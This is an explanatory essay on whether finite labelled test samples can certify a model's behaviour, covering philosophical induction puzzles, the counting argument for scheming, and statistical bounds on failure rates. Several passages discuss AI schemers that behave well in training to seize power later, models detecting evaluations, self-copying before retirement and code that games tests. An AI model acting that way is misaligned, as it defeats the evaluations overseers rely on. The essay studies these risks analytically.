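# How far a finite set of labelled examples can certify a model's behaviour beyond that set

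## What is being certified, and from what

Developers test a machine-learning model by checking its outputs on some inputs, then draw conclusions about inputs nobody has tried. Learning theory is the mathematical study of what can be inferred from a sample about the rule behind it, including when such conclusions are sound. Suppose a company builds a chat assistant, and its staff read the assistant's reply in each of 1,000 conversations and judge them all acceptable. The company would like to tell its customers that the assistant is safe, but those customers will have millions of conversations, nearly all of them different from the 1,000 that were checked.

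Each of the 1,000 labelled examples consists of an input, the model's output, and a judgement of whether that output is acceptable. The input includes everything the model receives before it replies, such as earlier turns and the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions, placed before the user's words). Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so each example records one of the many replies that the same input could produce.

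A certificate is a stated claim about untested behaviour, together with the assumptions and evidence that make it hold. People who verify software use the word for the evidence alone. *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann's 2026 plan for a research programme at the British funding agency ARIA, defines a specification as a statement of which behaviours are acceptable and a certificate as the evidence that a system meets it. Under either definition, the company has to write down what "safe" means before anyone can ask whether 1,000 conversations support a claim of safety.

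### Four claims

The weakest claim the company could be making is that the assistant has a low average failure rate. This means that p ≤ e, where p is the share of real conversations in which the reply is unacceptable and e is the error rate the company will tolerate. The claim doesn't limit where the failures fall. If one conversation in 1,000 comes from a person in a mental-health crisis, and the assistant answers half of those badly, these failures add only 0.05 percentage points to p. The company's sample would contain about one such conversation, and the assistant may well have answered it acceptably.

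A company that worries about this case wants the failure rate to be tolerable in each environment separately, where an environment is a kind of situation with its own distribution of inputs. *Alignment via Generalization* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) gives the example of a self-driving system that learns by imitating human drivers. Model A predicts ordinary trajectories on wide roads slightly better than model B does, but it handles rare hazards worse. A gets the better average score over everyday driving, although it is much more dangerous. The paper proposes replacing the single average with many requirements, each with its own inputs, loss (a number that measures how bad an output is) and acceptable threshold. Once a car imitates well enough on wide roads, further improvement there does not count, so it cannot make up for hitting things.

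A guarantee for every environment needs more evidence than a guarantee for the average, because each environment needs its own examples. It also needs some account of what the environments are. Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, the first version of the ARIA plan, asked for a guarantee that covers an infinite family of plausible starting conditions and keeps the chance of an unsafe outcome below a set percentage in each. Nobody can test every member of an infinite family, so such a guarantee always depends on an assumption that connects the tested conditions to the untested ones.

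Requiring correct behaviour on every input is stricter still, since it allows no failures. In *Learning Theory*, a list of open research problems, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) gives the reason for wanting this. An argument from average behaviour offers little assurance if an attacker can force the model into a rare but unsafe state. An attacker searches for bad inputs rather than drawing them at random, so rarity is only a partial defence. AISI also points to medicine, law and policy-making, where a single error could do substantial harm.

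Dalrymple notes that a failure in an evaluation establishes that there is a problem, while a clean evaluation gives very little confidence about prompts outside the test set. This is right for a claim about every input, which one counterexample refutes and no incomplete list of successes proves, but it is too pessimistic about the average. A thousand clean conversations drawn at random from real use support a claim about p that can be quantified statistically.

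The last claim is that the assistant has a good underlying disposition. A developer who describes a model as honest, or as caring about its users, is describing a standing cause of its behaviour, and expects that cause to keep working in conversations that nobody foresaw. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026), which applies Aristotle's account of character to language models, lists several causes that could produce the same compliant reply:

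- a stable representation of the value at stake
- a rule of thumb that responds to signs of an evaluation
- a refusal mechanism
- a shortcut to reward
- a policy of strategic deception

Even a complete table of the assistant's replies to every possible input would not show which mechanism produced them, since different mechanisms can compute the same table. Santos-Grueiro (2026) therefore argues in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* that behavioural tests can find violations and bound compliance under the tested conditions, but do not identify the objective behind that compliance.

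The first three claims are ordered by strength. If the assistant is correct on every input, it behaves well in every environment. If it behaves well in every environment, it also behaves well on average, provided that real use is a mixture of those environments. The disposition claim needs evidence about causes, which the every-input claim does not, but it does not imply the other three, because an assistant with a good disposition can still get a drug dose wrong.

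None of the four claims is about what the assistant can do. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, distinguish capability, roughly what a model would usually succeed at if it tried, from propensity, how it tends to behave. A model may know how to teach someone to build a bioweapon but refrain from doing so. The company's 1,000 acceptable replies are evidence about the assistant's propensity, and it could still have a great deal of dangerous capability.

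### Conditions of testing and conditions of use

The test distribution is the probability of each input appearing in testing, and the deployment distribution is the same for real use. Distribution shift is any difference between the two. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) gives two examples. In one, a car is tested on data with very little snow, and a customer then drives it through snow on nearly every trip. In the other, a language model is tested on few toxic prompts and then used by people who write in toxic language most of the time. Both systems still behave as they did in testing on any given input, but their failure rates can change a great deal because the inputs on which they fail have become common.

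The form of the inputs can also shift between testing and use. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young criticise tests that describe a situation in a few lines and ask the model what it would do. In an example they construct, the prompt states that the model's developer will retire it tomorrow and that it could secretly copy itself, then asks whether it would. An agent is a model inside a scaffold, which is software that feeds it information and carries out its commands. An agent in that position would find the same facts scattered among chat messages about lunch, a cheerful email about the upgrade and a listing of files, and nobody would ask it the question. A tester who relies on the short prompt must assume both that the model's answers carry over to the scaffolded agent and that the agent's behaviour carries over from one real situation to another. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young think the first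 assumption is strong and unsubstantiated, though they concede that their case against it is preliminary.

Even a small change in conditions can take a model outside the test distribution. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (Lamb, Torr and Rudner, 2026) certifies judges, which are models that grade another model's outputs. Each certificate holds while the other model's weights, procedure for choosing words, system prompt and mix of prompts stay fixed. If the developer edits the system prompt, the certificate must be recomputed on labelled examples from the new conditions. The test inputs can still be adversarial, and one of the paper's benchmarks consists of jailbreaks, which are prompts written to defeat a model's safety training. A certificate from such a sample is valid when the inputs in use come from the same distribution.

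A further difficulty is that some models react to the difference between testing and use. Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested, which may change its behaviour. Santos-Grueiro distinguishes an incidental form, in which the model has merely overfitted to regular features of tests, from a strategic form, in which it behaves differently to satisfy different objectives in the two settings. He points out that the two forms look alike during the test. AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), a press release for a review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, reports that some models can already tell evaluation from deployment and alter their behaviour accordingly.

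What a tester can learn also depends on access to the model. A black-box tester sees only inputs and outputs. Srivastava divides black-box testers into passive ones, who draw inputs from the test distribution, and adaptive ones, who choose each input based on the outputs so far, as a person probing for weaknesses does. White-box access adds the model's weights and internal activations (the numbers it computes on the way to an output). Srivastava's white-box tester can also draw inputs from the deployment distribution. This is a separate advantage, so a comparison of black-box and white-box testing has to distinguish its effect from the effect of seeing the model's internals.

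The remaining ingredient is the hypothesis class, the set of functions that the tester assumes contains the model. Two points determine a curve only if it is already known to be a straight line. If the assistant could be any function from conversations to replies, its 1,000 known replies would place no logical restriction on its next one. A narrower class rules out some of the ways the assistant could behave in new conversations. For a modern model, the natural class is everything that a neural network of its size and design can compute, which is enormous.

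### Sources of error

The company can draw the wrong conclusion from the 1,000 conversations if there are too few of them, they come from the wrong distribution, or their labels are wrong. Collecting more conversations of the same kind helps only with the first problem.

Jo and Wilson (2025), in *Position*, adapt a model of test scores from psychological testing. In the classical version, a score on a question is the true performance plus random noise, and the noise averages out over many questions. For language models, they add terms for the phrasing of the question, the surrounding context, and settings such as how randomly the model chooses words. These shift the score in a consistent direction. Test-writers usually give each question a single phrasing, and the same few people write all of them, so any effect their style has on the model can persist however many questions they add. A score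 with a narrow margin of error may therefore be a precise estimate of something other than the model's true performance.

Wrong labels are harder to notice, because the record looks the same with or without them. If the company's readers never check the assistant's citations, a sample full of invented ones will look clean whether it holds 1,000 conversations or a million. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua describe a model that writes a sophisticated program that passes every supplied test but contains a subtle bug. A tester who takes the tests as the standard will label that program acceptable. They contrast this with formal mathematics, where a sound proof checker can settle whether a proof is valid and the label matches what people want. Most of what a chat assistant does has no such checker, and AISI observes that people cannot reliably judge an AI's behaviour in every situation the AI might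 encounter.

When another model labels the responses, the problem shifts to whether its labels are correct, and part of that problem can be measured. Lamb and colleagues assume that every pair of prompt and response has a true label, and their certificate puts an upper bound on how often the judge departs from it. A company with a certified judge therefore knows something about the quality of its labels, but not yet how often the assistant misbehaves.

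### Training examples and fresh examples

It also matters whether these conversations were in the assistant's training data. Training adjusts a model until it scores well on the training examples, so good outputs on those examples are weak evidence about its outputs on others. Fresh examples are those the tester draws after the model is final, independently of how it was made. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua's validation method fixes the model before drawing fresh examples, so it needs no assumption about how large the hypothesis class is. They would also hold back whole requirements, because a car can pass fresh examples of every hazard it trained on and still fail at a kind of hazard its designers left out.

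Test examples stop being fresh once their results are used to change or choose the model. If the company finds three bad replies, retrains the assistant until they disappear and runs the same 1,000 conversations again, it is testing on training examples. Choosing the best of ten versions by their scores on the 1,000 conversations is a milder form of the same problem.

Training examples can still serve as evidence. Lamb and colleagues certify judges on the same data they used to train them, but accept a penalty that grows with the complexity of the adjustment made in training. They measure that complexity by the length of a compressed description of the adjustment, including a record of which version they picked. A short description leaves little room for the judge to have fitted its examples by accident.

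### Why alignment depends on the answer

Alignment is the attempt to make AI systems act as people intend. *You Are What You Eat* (2025), a position paper, argues that most modern alignment techniques work by shaping the distribution of the training data. If so, these techniques affect behaviour on inputs outside that data only indirectly, and developers who train a model on examples of good conduct and then test it on further examples rely on generalisation twice, once from the training examples and once from the test examples.

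AISI writes in its problem statement on generalisation that training sets fix behaviour "only on the narrow slice of inputs they contain". Infinitely many functions match the same data but differ on other inputs. A model's inductive bias is whatever makes training settle on one of these functions rather than another, and AISI lists the training algorithm, the architecture and the order of the training material among its sources. The worst case AISI describes is a model that behaves like an aligned one throughout training and then pursues harmful goals after release.

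The statement is mathematically true, but it applies equally to a program that sorts photographs of cats, which may work well on new photographs. It shows that the examples alone cannot rule out bad behaviour on other inputs, not that such behaviour is likely. Any confidence about those inputs has to come from another source, such as knowledge of the inductive bias, fresh samples from real use, or inspection of the model's internals.

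Developers mostly work without that knowledge. In the talk *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases*, a member of AISI's alignment team described the default approach as training a model on tasks where developers can check the answers, then using it on tasks where they can't and hoping that it works out. On the second set of tasks, developers face a distribution shift and have no trustworthy labels for measuring its effect.

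## Philosophical arguments about untested behaviour

### Hume, Goodman and Kripke

*A not-too-simple solution to Goodman's New Riddle of induction* (Scorzato, 2025) traces the problem of inferring unobserved cases from observed ones to David Hume, who held in 1739 that a past regularity does not on its own justify a prediction about the future. In one of Hume's examples, people expect the next loaf of bread to nourish them because bread always has. They can defend this expectation by saying that nature is uniform, but their evidence is that nature has been uniform so far, so the defence assumes what it is supposed to support. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (Aaronson, 2011) retells a joke about this circularity, in which the Anti-Inductivists believe that the future won't resemble the past and defend the belief, which has made them poor and miserable, by saying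 that it has never worked before.

Nelson Goodman pointed out in 1955 that even if we set Hume's problem aside and grant that regularities continue, we still don't know which regularities to rely on. He defined a new colour word, "grue", which *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) explains as describing anything that is green before a certain date or blue after it. If the date lies in the future, every emerald examined so far fits both "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue", but the two statements imply different colours for emeralds after that date.

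Goodman answered the objection that "grue" is contrived because its definition refers to a date by arguing that this depends on the language. Let "bleen" mean blue before the date and green after it. People who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" as "grue before the date and bleen afterwards", so "green" would look contrived to them. Goodman concluded that the only reason to prefer "green" is that it is entrenched in our practices. Aaronson is less pessimistic. He writes that people who choose basic concepts that fit the world poorly should expect clumsy descriptions and wrong predictions, though he doesn't think that computational complexity solves the riddle.

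Saul Kripke's 1982 book on Ludwig Wittgenstein poses a puzzle about what a person has meant by a word. A woman who has never added numbers as large as 57 is asked for 68 + 57 and answers 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" she has always meant "quus", a function that gives the ordinary sum when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. All her past calculations fit both functions, so they can't show that 125 is the right answer. Hume and Goodman ask what will happen next, whereas Kripke's sceptic asks what fact about the woman makes it true that she was adding. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) describes this as a challenge to the idea that there are any facts about what words mean. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (Barman, Naim and Asher, 2026) applies the puzzle to language models.

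Barman and colleagues argue that the woman's record cannot establish that she is disposed to add when the numbers are larger, because it fits a disposition to "quadd" just as well. Kripke's own solution is that a way of applying a rule to new cases is correct if it survives continuing correction by other people in the community. Barman and colleagues observe that speakers get this correction all the time, whereas a benchmark only compares a model's answers with judgements that people recorded beforehand.

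A neural network differs from Kripke's speaker in that, once training ends, its weights determine how probable each output is for every input, including inputs nobody has tried. Claims about a model's failure rate, whether on average, in each environment or on every input, are therefore already true or false. The tester just hasn't observed which, so the difficulty is Goodman's. Kripke's puzzle applies more to the claim that a model has a good disposition. "This model follows the rule of honesty" is an interpretation of what the weights compute, and many different rules fit whatever part of that behaviour anyone has examined. Those rules can also give different answers on other inputs. The models that Barman and colleagues tested add almost perfectly up to the number lengths in their training data, but their accuracy collapses on longer numbers, although the rule for addition is the same.

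### Arvan's impossibility argument

The most sweeping application of these puzzles to AI comes from Arvan (2025), a philosopher at the University of Tampa. In *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals*, an opinion article for Scientific American, Arvan argues that it is provably impossible to reliably align language models.

He begins with the scale of ChatGPT, which by his figures has around 100 billion simulated neurons and 1.75 trillion adjustable parameters. He argues that people can put it into so many situations that the number of functions it might have learned is effectively infinite. (Strictly, a model with a limited input length has a finite number of possible inputs, but nobody could test more than a tiny fraction of them.) All evidence about its behaviour therefore comes from a very small subset of the situations that matter. For example, no safety test has examined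 a model that really holds power over humanity, because testers can only simulate that.

Arvan then compares the function "tell humans the truth" with a second function, which is to tell humans the truth until the model gains power over humanity at midnight on January 1, 2026, and then to lie in pursuit of its own goals. Both fit all the data from before that date, so he concludes that no research can establish which one a model has learned until it is too late. He extends this conclusion to research on models' internals, because observations of those are also a finite sample. He proposes instead treating AI as societies treat people, with police, armies and social practices that reward good behaviour and deter bad.

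January 2026 passed without any model gaining power over humanity, so a model with that function would always tell the truth from now on. The argument still holds, because anyone can substitute a later date.

The comparison does establish that the data do not entail the good function. But a company deciding whether to release an assistant wants to know how probable the bad function is. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, splits that question into two parts:

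odds after the data = odds before the data × (probability of the data under the good function ÷ probability of the data under the bad function)

Both of Arvan's functions predict the same data, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds don't change. If permanent truth-telling was a million times more probable than the dated version beforehand, it still is, and the two remain equally probable if they started that way. Neither the data nor the fact that both functions fit them is evidence for one set of starting odds over the other.

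Arvan also argues that misalignment is always far more probable than alignment, because infinitely many misaligned functions fit the same data as any aligned one. This doesn't follow, since infinitely many possibilities can have a small total probability. Suppose someone assigns a probability of 1/2 to permanent truth-telling, 1/4 to truth-telling that ends on day 1, 1/8 to truth-telling that ends on day 2, and so on. The infinitely many versions that end have a total probability of 1/2. Ten days of truth-telling rule out the first ten end dates and raise the probability of permanent truth-telling to about 99.9%. But the starting probabilities are arbitrary, and someone who puts nearly all the probability of misalignment on a single end date next year will learn almost nothing from those ten days.

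A less arbitrary choice is to give more weight to rules with shorter descriptions. *Law without law* (2017), a paper on the foundations of physics, compares an ordinary rule with a copy that flips after step N, where N is a large number that takes a long description to specify. Among rules that have held so far, those with shorter descriptions tend to have fewer expected future exceptions in total, which favours the rule without the flip. This advantage depends on how much the flip adds to the description, so it is small when the flip is set to a calendar date, which can be specified briefly.

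### Bridges, people and models

The argument also seems to prove too much. A bridge that has stood for fifty years fits both "carries traffic" and "carries traffic until a set date, then collapses", and a friend's long record of honesty fits "honest until a set date" too. If this made reliable alignment impossible, it would make reliable bridges and friends impossible as well. The argument would also undermine Arvan's own remedy, because the evidence that police and armies deter misbehaviour consists of past cases, which fit "deters until a set date" equally well.

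Arvan's best reply is that language models differ from bridges. Engineers have a theory of steel and loads that covers conditions nobody has tried on a particular bridge, and a bridge has no tendency to hold up during inspections and fall afterwards. A model may recognise a test, and a model with bad goals has a reason to behave well until it can safely stop. The bad function therefore need not change on an arbitrary date. A strategic agent could naturally change its conduct once it has power, and nobody can safely create that condition in a test. People may behave this way too, but most individuals have limited power, and others keep watching and correcting them, a role that Arvan gives to the police and Kripke gives, roughly, to the community.

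The history of engineering gives this reply some support. *You Are What You Eat* considers the objection that trial and error has been enough for machine learning so far, and answers with the example of the steam engine. Early builders got by with tinkering, but as they pushed engines to more extreme pressures and temperatures, people died in accidents, and builders came to need a theory of heat to make the engines safe.

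I think the reply succeeds, but it changes the argument. The original relied on logic alone, whereas this one relies on the facts that models can detect tests, that they might have long-term goals, and that nobody has a good theory of how they generalise. Its narrower conclusion is that a behavioural record cannot by itself certify a model's behaviour in conditions that the model can tell apart from every test. Theorems on indistinguishable models make this precise. How likely training is to produce such a model remains an open question.

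### The no-free-lunch theorem and inductive bias

How far labelled examples can certify a model's behaviour on other inputs depends on the inductive bias of training. The no-free-lunch theorem, which David Wolpert proved in the 1990s, covers the case where no bias is better than any other. Suppose each of a finite number of inputs has a correct label of yes or no, and every assignment of labels to inputs is equally probable. After seeing the correct labels of some inputs, every learning method has an expected error of one half on the rest.

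The proof is by counting. With N inputs and n known labels, 2^(N − n) assignments agree with the known labels, and exactly half of them label any given unseen input yes. For example, if there are eight inputs and six known labels, four assignments remain. Each of the two unseen inputs is labelled yes in two of them and no in the other two, so averaged over the four, even a clever learner does no better than a coin flip on those inputs.

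This depends on counting errors only on unseen inputs and on treating all assignments as equally probable. The second assumption is very strong, since it amounts to a world without patterns. For the company in the previous section, it means that a coin toss decides whether each of the chat assistant's replies is acceptable. The company's run of 1,000 acceptable replies would then have a probability of 1 in 2^1000, or about 1 in 10^301, so seeing such a run is an excellent reason to reject the assumption.

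Neural-network training is also very far from a uniform choice among the functions that fit. *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Belrose and Pope, 2024) illustrates this with a network that learns to add four-digit numbers. There are 100 million possible pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible sums, so the number of functions from pairs to sums has about 430 million digits. Fixing the answers to the 992 training problems shortens that number by only about 4,270 digits, and almost all the remaining functions get almost every other sum wrong. A uniform choice among them would practically never produce a network that can add, yet real networks do generalise to problems outside the training set.

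Neural networks can represent functions that fit their training data but fail on other data. Belrose and Pope cite work by Goldstein and colleagues, who rewarded networks for failing on held-out data. The resulting networks had nearly perfect training accuracy but did no better than chance on a test set. Their weights were usually close to those that ordinary training produces, but in the example that Belrose and Pope show, ordinary training instead reached 98.5% accuracy on the test set.

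Part of the explanation is that training searches over weights, and many settings of the weights can compute the same function. A commenter on Belrose and Pope's essay notes that simpler functions have more settings that compute them, so even weights picked at random would tend to compute simple functions. The search procedure, usually stochastic gradient descent, also matters. It starts from random weights and repeatedly adjusts them to reduce the loss on one small batch of examples after another. *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) points to cases where a network that already has zero training error does badly on test data, then improves with further training, possibly because the extra training gives the inductive bias more time to take effect.

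A bias towards simplicity does not necessarily favour the behaviour developers want. *You Are What You Eat* argues that two networks can perform equally well on the training set but generalise differently because they compute their outputs in essentially different ways. Representing all the exceptions and fine distinctions in a detailed statement of values can take many parameters, and a rough heuristic that complies with the statement on most training inputs may need fewer.

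The paper makes this exact with a result from singular learning theory, a mathematical account of Bayesian learning in models such as neural networks. Compare a simple solution that is slightly wrong with a complex one that does what the data specify. Let d be the extra loss per example of the simple solution, and c the extra complexity of the accurate one. Ignoring smaller terms, Bayesian learning prefers the simple solution as long as

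n / ln n < c / d

If c = 10 and d = 0.01, the simple solution is favoured until there are about 9,100 examples, and the accurate one is favoured after that. Gradient descent is not Bayesian learning, but the paper cites an experiment on small transformers in which training also moved from a simple solution to a complex one. In that experiment the bias towards simplicity helped, because the simple solution generalised while the complex one had memorised.

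More data helps here only because d is above zero. Arvan's two functions fit the training data equally well, so for them d is zero, and the simpler one remains favoured however many examples are added. The honest function seems simpler, since the other contains an honest policy, a dishonest policy and a switch between them. However, a single goal might lead a model to be honest while it is weak and dishonest once it is strong, without a separate switch.

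### The counting argument for scheming

Carlsmith calls a model with such a goal a schemer. It performs well in training as part of a strategy for gaining power later, for itself or for other AIs. In *Scheming AIs*, he estimated a roughly 25% probability that standard training methods would produce one. The estimate assumes a model that is somewhat better than human, pursues goals coherently, understands its own situation, and is trained on long and varied real-world tasks.

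The counting argument is one reason to take seriously the possibility that training produces a schemer. Suppose training rewards a model for collecting gold coins during an episode (one attempt at a task). A model that isn't a schemer does well only if it wants something quite specific, such as the coins, something that nearly always accompanies them, or the reward itself. A schemer collects coins to get through training and pursue its own goal later, so that goal can be almost anything that lies beyond the episode. There are therefore more schemers than non-schemers among the possible high-scoring models, and other things being equal, we should expect training to select a schemer.

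Carlsmith doesn't accept this strict version, which treats training as a uniform draw from individual models. He notes that most arrangements of car parts aren't cars, but people build cars anyway. Knowing that Bob's town has ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one also reveals little about where he ate if nobody knows which food he prefers. Even a very large count may take few training steps to overcome. Suppose there were 2^100 scheming goals for every other goal, a ratio he made up, and each step of training could at least halve the set. Training would then favour finding a non-schemer if doing so were worth 100 extra steps, and he understands that a very large run may involve more than a million. He gives more weight to a "hazy" version of the argument. There seem to be many ways to become a schemer and still score well, so the possibility deserves substantial weight without a good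 account of why training would avoid it.

Belrose and Pope put the probability that scheming emerges spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less. They parody the counting argument for scheming using the addition network. Far more networks memorise than generalise, so by the same reasoning training should produce one that memorises, but it doesn't. They attribute the error to the principle of indifference, which gives every outcome equal probability when there is no reason to favour any, and they think the hazy version of the counting argument relies on it too.

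The principle gives different answers depending on how one describes the outcomes. A May 2026 post, *counting arguments in ai safety*, illustrates this with Bertrand's paradox, which concerns the probability that a random chord of a circle is longer than a side of an equilateral triangle inscribed in the circle. The probability is 1/3 if one picks two random endpoints, 1/2 if one picks a random point along a radius, and 1/4 if one picks a random midpoint inside the circle. Each method is uniform over a different quantity, so the question has no answer until someone specifies how the chord is drawn. The post argues that the same is true of a "random" AI goal.

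One weakness of the parody is that success on fresh problems rules out memorisation but not scheming. A network that merely memorised its training problems will get fresh ones wrong. A schemer will get them right for the same reason that it got the training problems right, because, as a commenter on Belrose and Pope's essay argues, giving the right answers during training is the best way to serve almost any goal. The success of neural networks on held-out data therefore refutes the uniform prior over functions, but it is little evidence about whether training favours schemers or non-schemers, since both would succeed.

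Other defenders of the counting argument replace the uniform prior with one weighted by simplicity. Suppose a model is a program of fixed length. If a short specification is enough to produce some behaviour, the remaining bits can take any value, so many programs produce that behaviour. Counting programs therefore gives roughly the same weighting as favouring simplicity. This prior predicts that networks generalise, so the parody doesn't apply to it.

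It is hard to say whether a bias towards simplicity favours schemers. Carlsmith complains that discussions of simplicity are often vague about which notion they mean and how training is supposed to select for it. A schemer's goal can be very short to write down, but a schemer also has to plan ahead and keep track of both the truth and the false account it gives. This takes extra computation, so a prior that penalises computing time counts against schemers. Belrose and Pope add that networks favour functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change, whereas a schemer has to change its behaviour dramatically in response to subtle cues.

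They also doubt that there are definite goals to count. In their view, a trained model has a collection of habits that different contexts activate, and people may or may not find it useful to summarise these as a goal. The philosopher Jerry Fodor asked whether a frog that snaps at flies is aiming at flies or at small black dots. They answer that nothing settles the matter, and that evolution only had to produce frogs that behave well in the situations they are likely to meet. That standard is adequate for a low average failure rate, but it leaves out the rare situations that concern people who worry about scheming, such as a real opportunity to seize power.

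A commenter on *counting arguments in ai safety* argues that friendly goals occupy a tiny share of almost any sensible space of minds, unless someone builds friendliness into the description of the space. The post's author replies that very few of the DNA sequences that could produce an animal as intelligent as a mouse would give it legs, yet it isn't hard to create a selection process that produces legs. The author accepts that counts are some evidence, but thinks they are weaker evidence the further they are from how training works.

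That seems about right to me, and it leaves both estimates with little support. A count of goals can't justify 25% without some link to what gradient descent selects. Rejecting the count doesn't justify 0.1% either, because that figure requires positive evidence that training steers away from schemers. Belrose and Pope present their evidence only briefly, and it concerns neural networks in general, so applying it to a model that understands and plans around its own training is a further extrapolation.

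## Sampling statistics when tests match the conditions of use

A tester who draws inputs at random from the deployment distribution can bound a model's failure rate without estimating how likely the model is to be scheming. The failure rate p is a fixed number, and if it is large, a long run of tests without a failure is improbable, whatever mechanism produces the model's replies. The bound applies only to the distribution sampled, so it doesn't rule out misbehaviour that occurs only when the model has an opportunity absent from that distribution.

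### A run of clean tests

If each conversation independently has probability p of containing an unacceptable reply, one conversation is clean with probability 1 − p, and n conversations are all clean with probability (1 − p)^n. Take the company whose staff found nothing wrong in 1,000 conversations. If p were 1%, the probability of such a record would be 0.99^1000, or about 1 in 23,000, so the company can reject that value with some confidence. To find the largest p that it cannot reject, it chooses an acceptable chance a of being wrong and solves

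(1 − p)^n = a, which for small p gives p ≈ ln(1/a) / n

With a = 0.05, ln(1/a) is almost exactly 3, so the bound is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. The company's 1,000 conversations therefore support the claim that p is at most 0.3%, which would still allow 3,000 bad replies in a million conversations.

The same formula gives the number of tests a claim needs. For p = 0.001, Srivastava calculates that a tester waits 1,000 tests on average for the first failure, that 2,996 tests give a 95% chance of seeing at least one, and that 4,606 give a 99% chance. (Solving the equation exactly reduces these to 2,995 and 4,603.) Raising the confidence from 95% to 99.9% multiplies the number of failure-free tests needed by only 2.3, while lowering the tolerated failure rate tenfold multiplies it by ten.

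The 95% describes the sampling procedure. If p is really above 0.3%, at most 5% of random samples of 1,000 will contain no failures and so mislead the company. This is different from a 95% probability that this particular assistant has p below 0.3%, which would require assuming how likely each value of p was before the test. Langford (2005), in *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification*, points out that the only unverifiable assumption is that the examples are drawn independently from the distribution of interest.

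A large sample may contain few independent examples. If the 1,000 conversations come from 50 customers, and failures depend mostly on who is talking, the company has closer to 50 examples and a bound near 6%. Asking the assistant the same question many times has a similar drawback. Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, distinguish the error caused by a limited number of prompts from the error caused by the model's random choice of words. Sampling more replies to each prompt shrinks only the second error. In their experiments, 64 replies per prompt made that error negligible, but the limited number of prompts still left a gap.

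### Failures that the readers miss

The calculation so far assumes that the company's readers notice every bad reply. Suppose they notice each one with probability s. A conversation then enters the record as a failure with probability sp, the chance of a clean record is (1 − sp)^n, and ruling out a failure rate above e requires

n ≥ ln(1/a) / (s e)

Showing with 95% confidence that the failure rate e is at most 0.001 requires 2,996 conversations with no failures found if readers catch every failure, 3,745 if they catch 80%, and 5,992 if they catch half.

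The company can measure s by planting known bad replies among the real ones. If its readers catch all 50 planted replies, the company can be 97.5% confident that s is at least 0.93. It then needs about 3,970 clean conversations to be 97.5% confident of the rest, which keeps the total chance of error to at most 5%. This method assumes that planted failures are as hard to spot as real ones, but a false claim that someone wrote for the exercise may be easier to catch than one that the model produced in the middle of a fluent answer.

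The formula also doesn't distinguish between kinds of failure. For example, readers who never check citations have s = 0 for invented ones. False alarms are much easier to deal with than misses, because a second reader can check the few conversations the first one flagged but would have to reread everything to find the misses.

### Estimating a failure rate

If the company finds three bad replies in 1,000, the rule of three no longer applies, but the company can use the same reasoning to find the largest p at which three or fewer failures would still have a 5% chance, which is about 0.77%. A computer can easily calculate this value from the binomial distribution, which gives the probability of each possible number of failures. Langford recommends this calculation over the common textbook approximation based on a bell curve. When there are no failures, the bell-curve method gives a margin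 of error of zero, as though testing had shown that the model never fails.

A cruder but very general tool is Hoeffding's inequality. It applies to any average of independent results between 0 and 1, so it also covers graded scores. If q is the observed rate, then

probability that q is further than e from p ≤ 2 exp(−2 n e²)

Setting the right-hand side equal to a gives n = ln(2/a) / (2e²). At 95% confidence, estimating p to within one percentage point takes 18,445 examples, and to within a tenth of a point takes 1.84 million. The zero-failure bound needed only 2,996 examples to rule out failure rates above 0.1%. Hoeffding's inequality requires more because it allows for the noisiest case, in which the model fails about half the time, while results from a model that almost never fails vary very little. In Langford's example, a weather forecaster is wrong on 38 days out of 100. The Hoeffding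 interval for the true error rate runs from 26% to 50%, and the exact interval from 30% to 47%. The advantage of the exact calculation grows as the observed error approaches zero, and safety claims usually concern error rates near zero.

A company that only has to decide whether to release the assistant may need fewer tests. *Statistical Model Checking* (Legay and Delahaye, 2010) surveys methods for deciding whether a random system meets a probability threshold by running it repeatedly. The tester sets two failure rates, one good enough to accept and one bad enough to reject, and treats either decision as acceptable if the true rate lies between them. In Abraham Wald's sequential test, the tester updates the ratio of the data's probability under the bad rate to its probability under the good rate, and stops once the ratio is low enough to accept or high enough to reject. With rates of 0.05%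 and 0.2% and a 5% chance of each kind of mistake, the company could accept after 1,961 clean conversations. Each failure would add about 920 more, and three failures within the first 800 would lead it to reject.

The company can check its results continuously here because it fixed the stopping rule in advance. If it instead kept sampling until it saw 2,996 clean conversations in a row, even a rather bad assistant would eventually produce such a run.

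### Using the same tests again

Reusing the same test conversations weakens the guarantee because each use is another chance to get a clean result by luck. Suppose the company has ten finished versions of its assistant and runs all of them on the same conversations. Each version with p above e has some chance of passing by luck, and the chance that at least one does can be up to ten times the original a. To keep the total at 5%, the company has to limit the chance for each version to 0.5%, which raises n from 2,996 to 5,299 for e = 0.001. The increase is modest because n grows with the logarithm of the number of versions.

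The company needs more examples when earlier results shape later versions, as when staff read the failures and retrain the assistant to remove them. It then has to allow for every version it might have built in response to any possible result. If the test returns only "pass" or "fail", 100 rounds of retraining have at most 2^100 possible histories, and the same calculation gives about 72,300 examples. That is still far fewer than a fresh test set for each round would require. Releasing exact scores or the failed conversations allows far more histories and so weakens the bound.

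*Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust* (2026) applies this accounting to AI agents that rewrite their own prompts and software and test each change on a benchmark. Its method, REUSE, reveals to the agent only whether a change was accepted, and spreads the permitted error over all possible histories of decisions. One older remedy adds noise to the scores so that no reported score depends much on any one example. Another, the Ladder mechanism, updates a leaderboard score only after a significant improvement.

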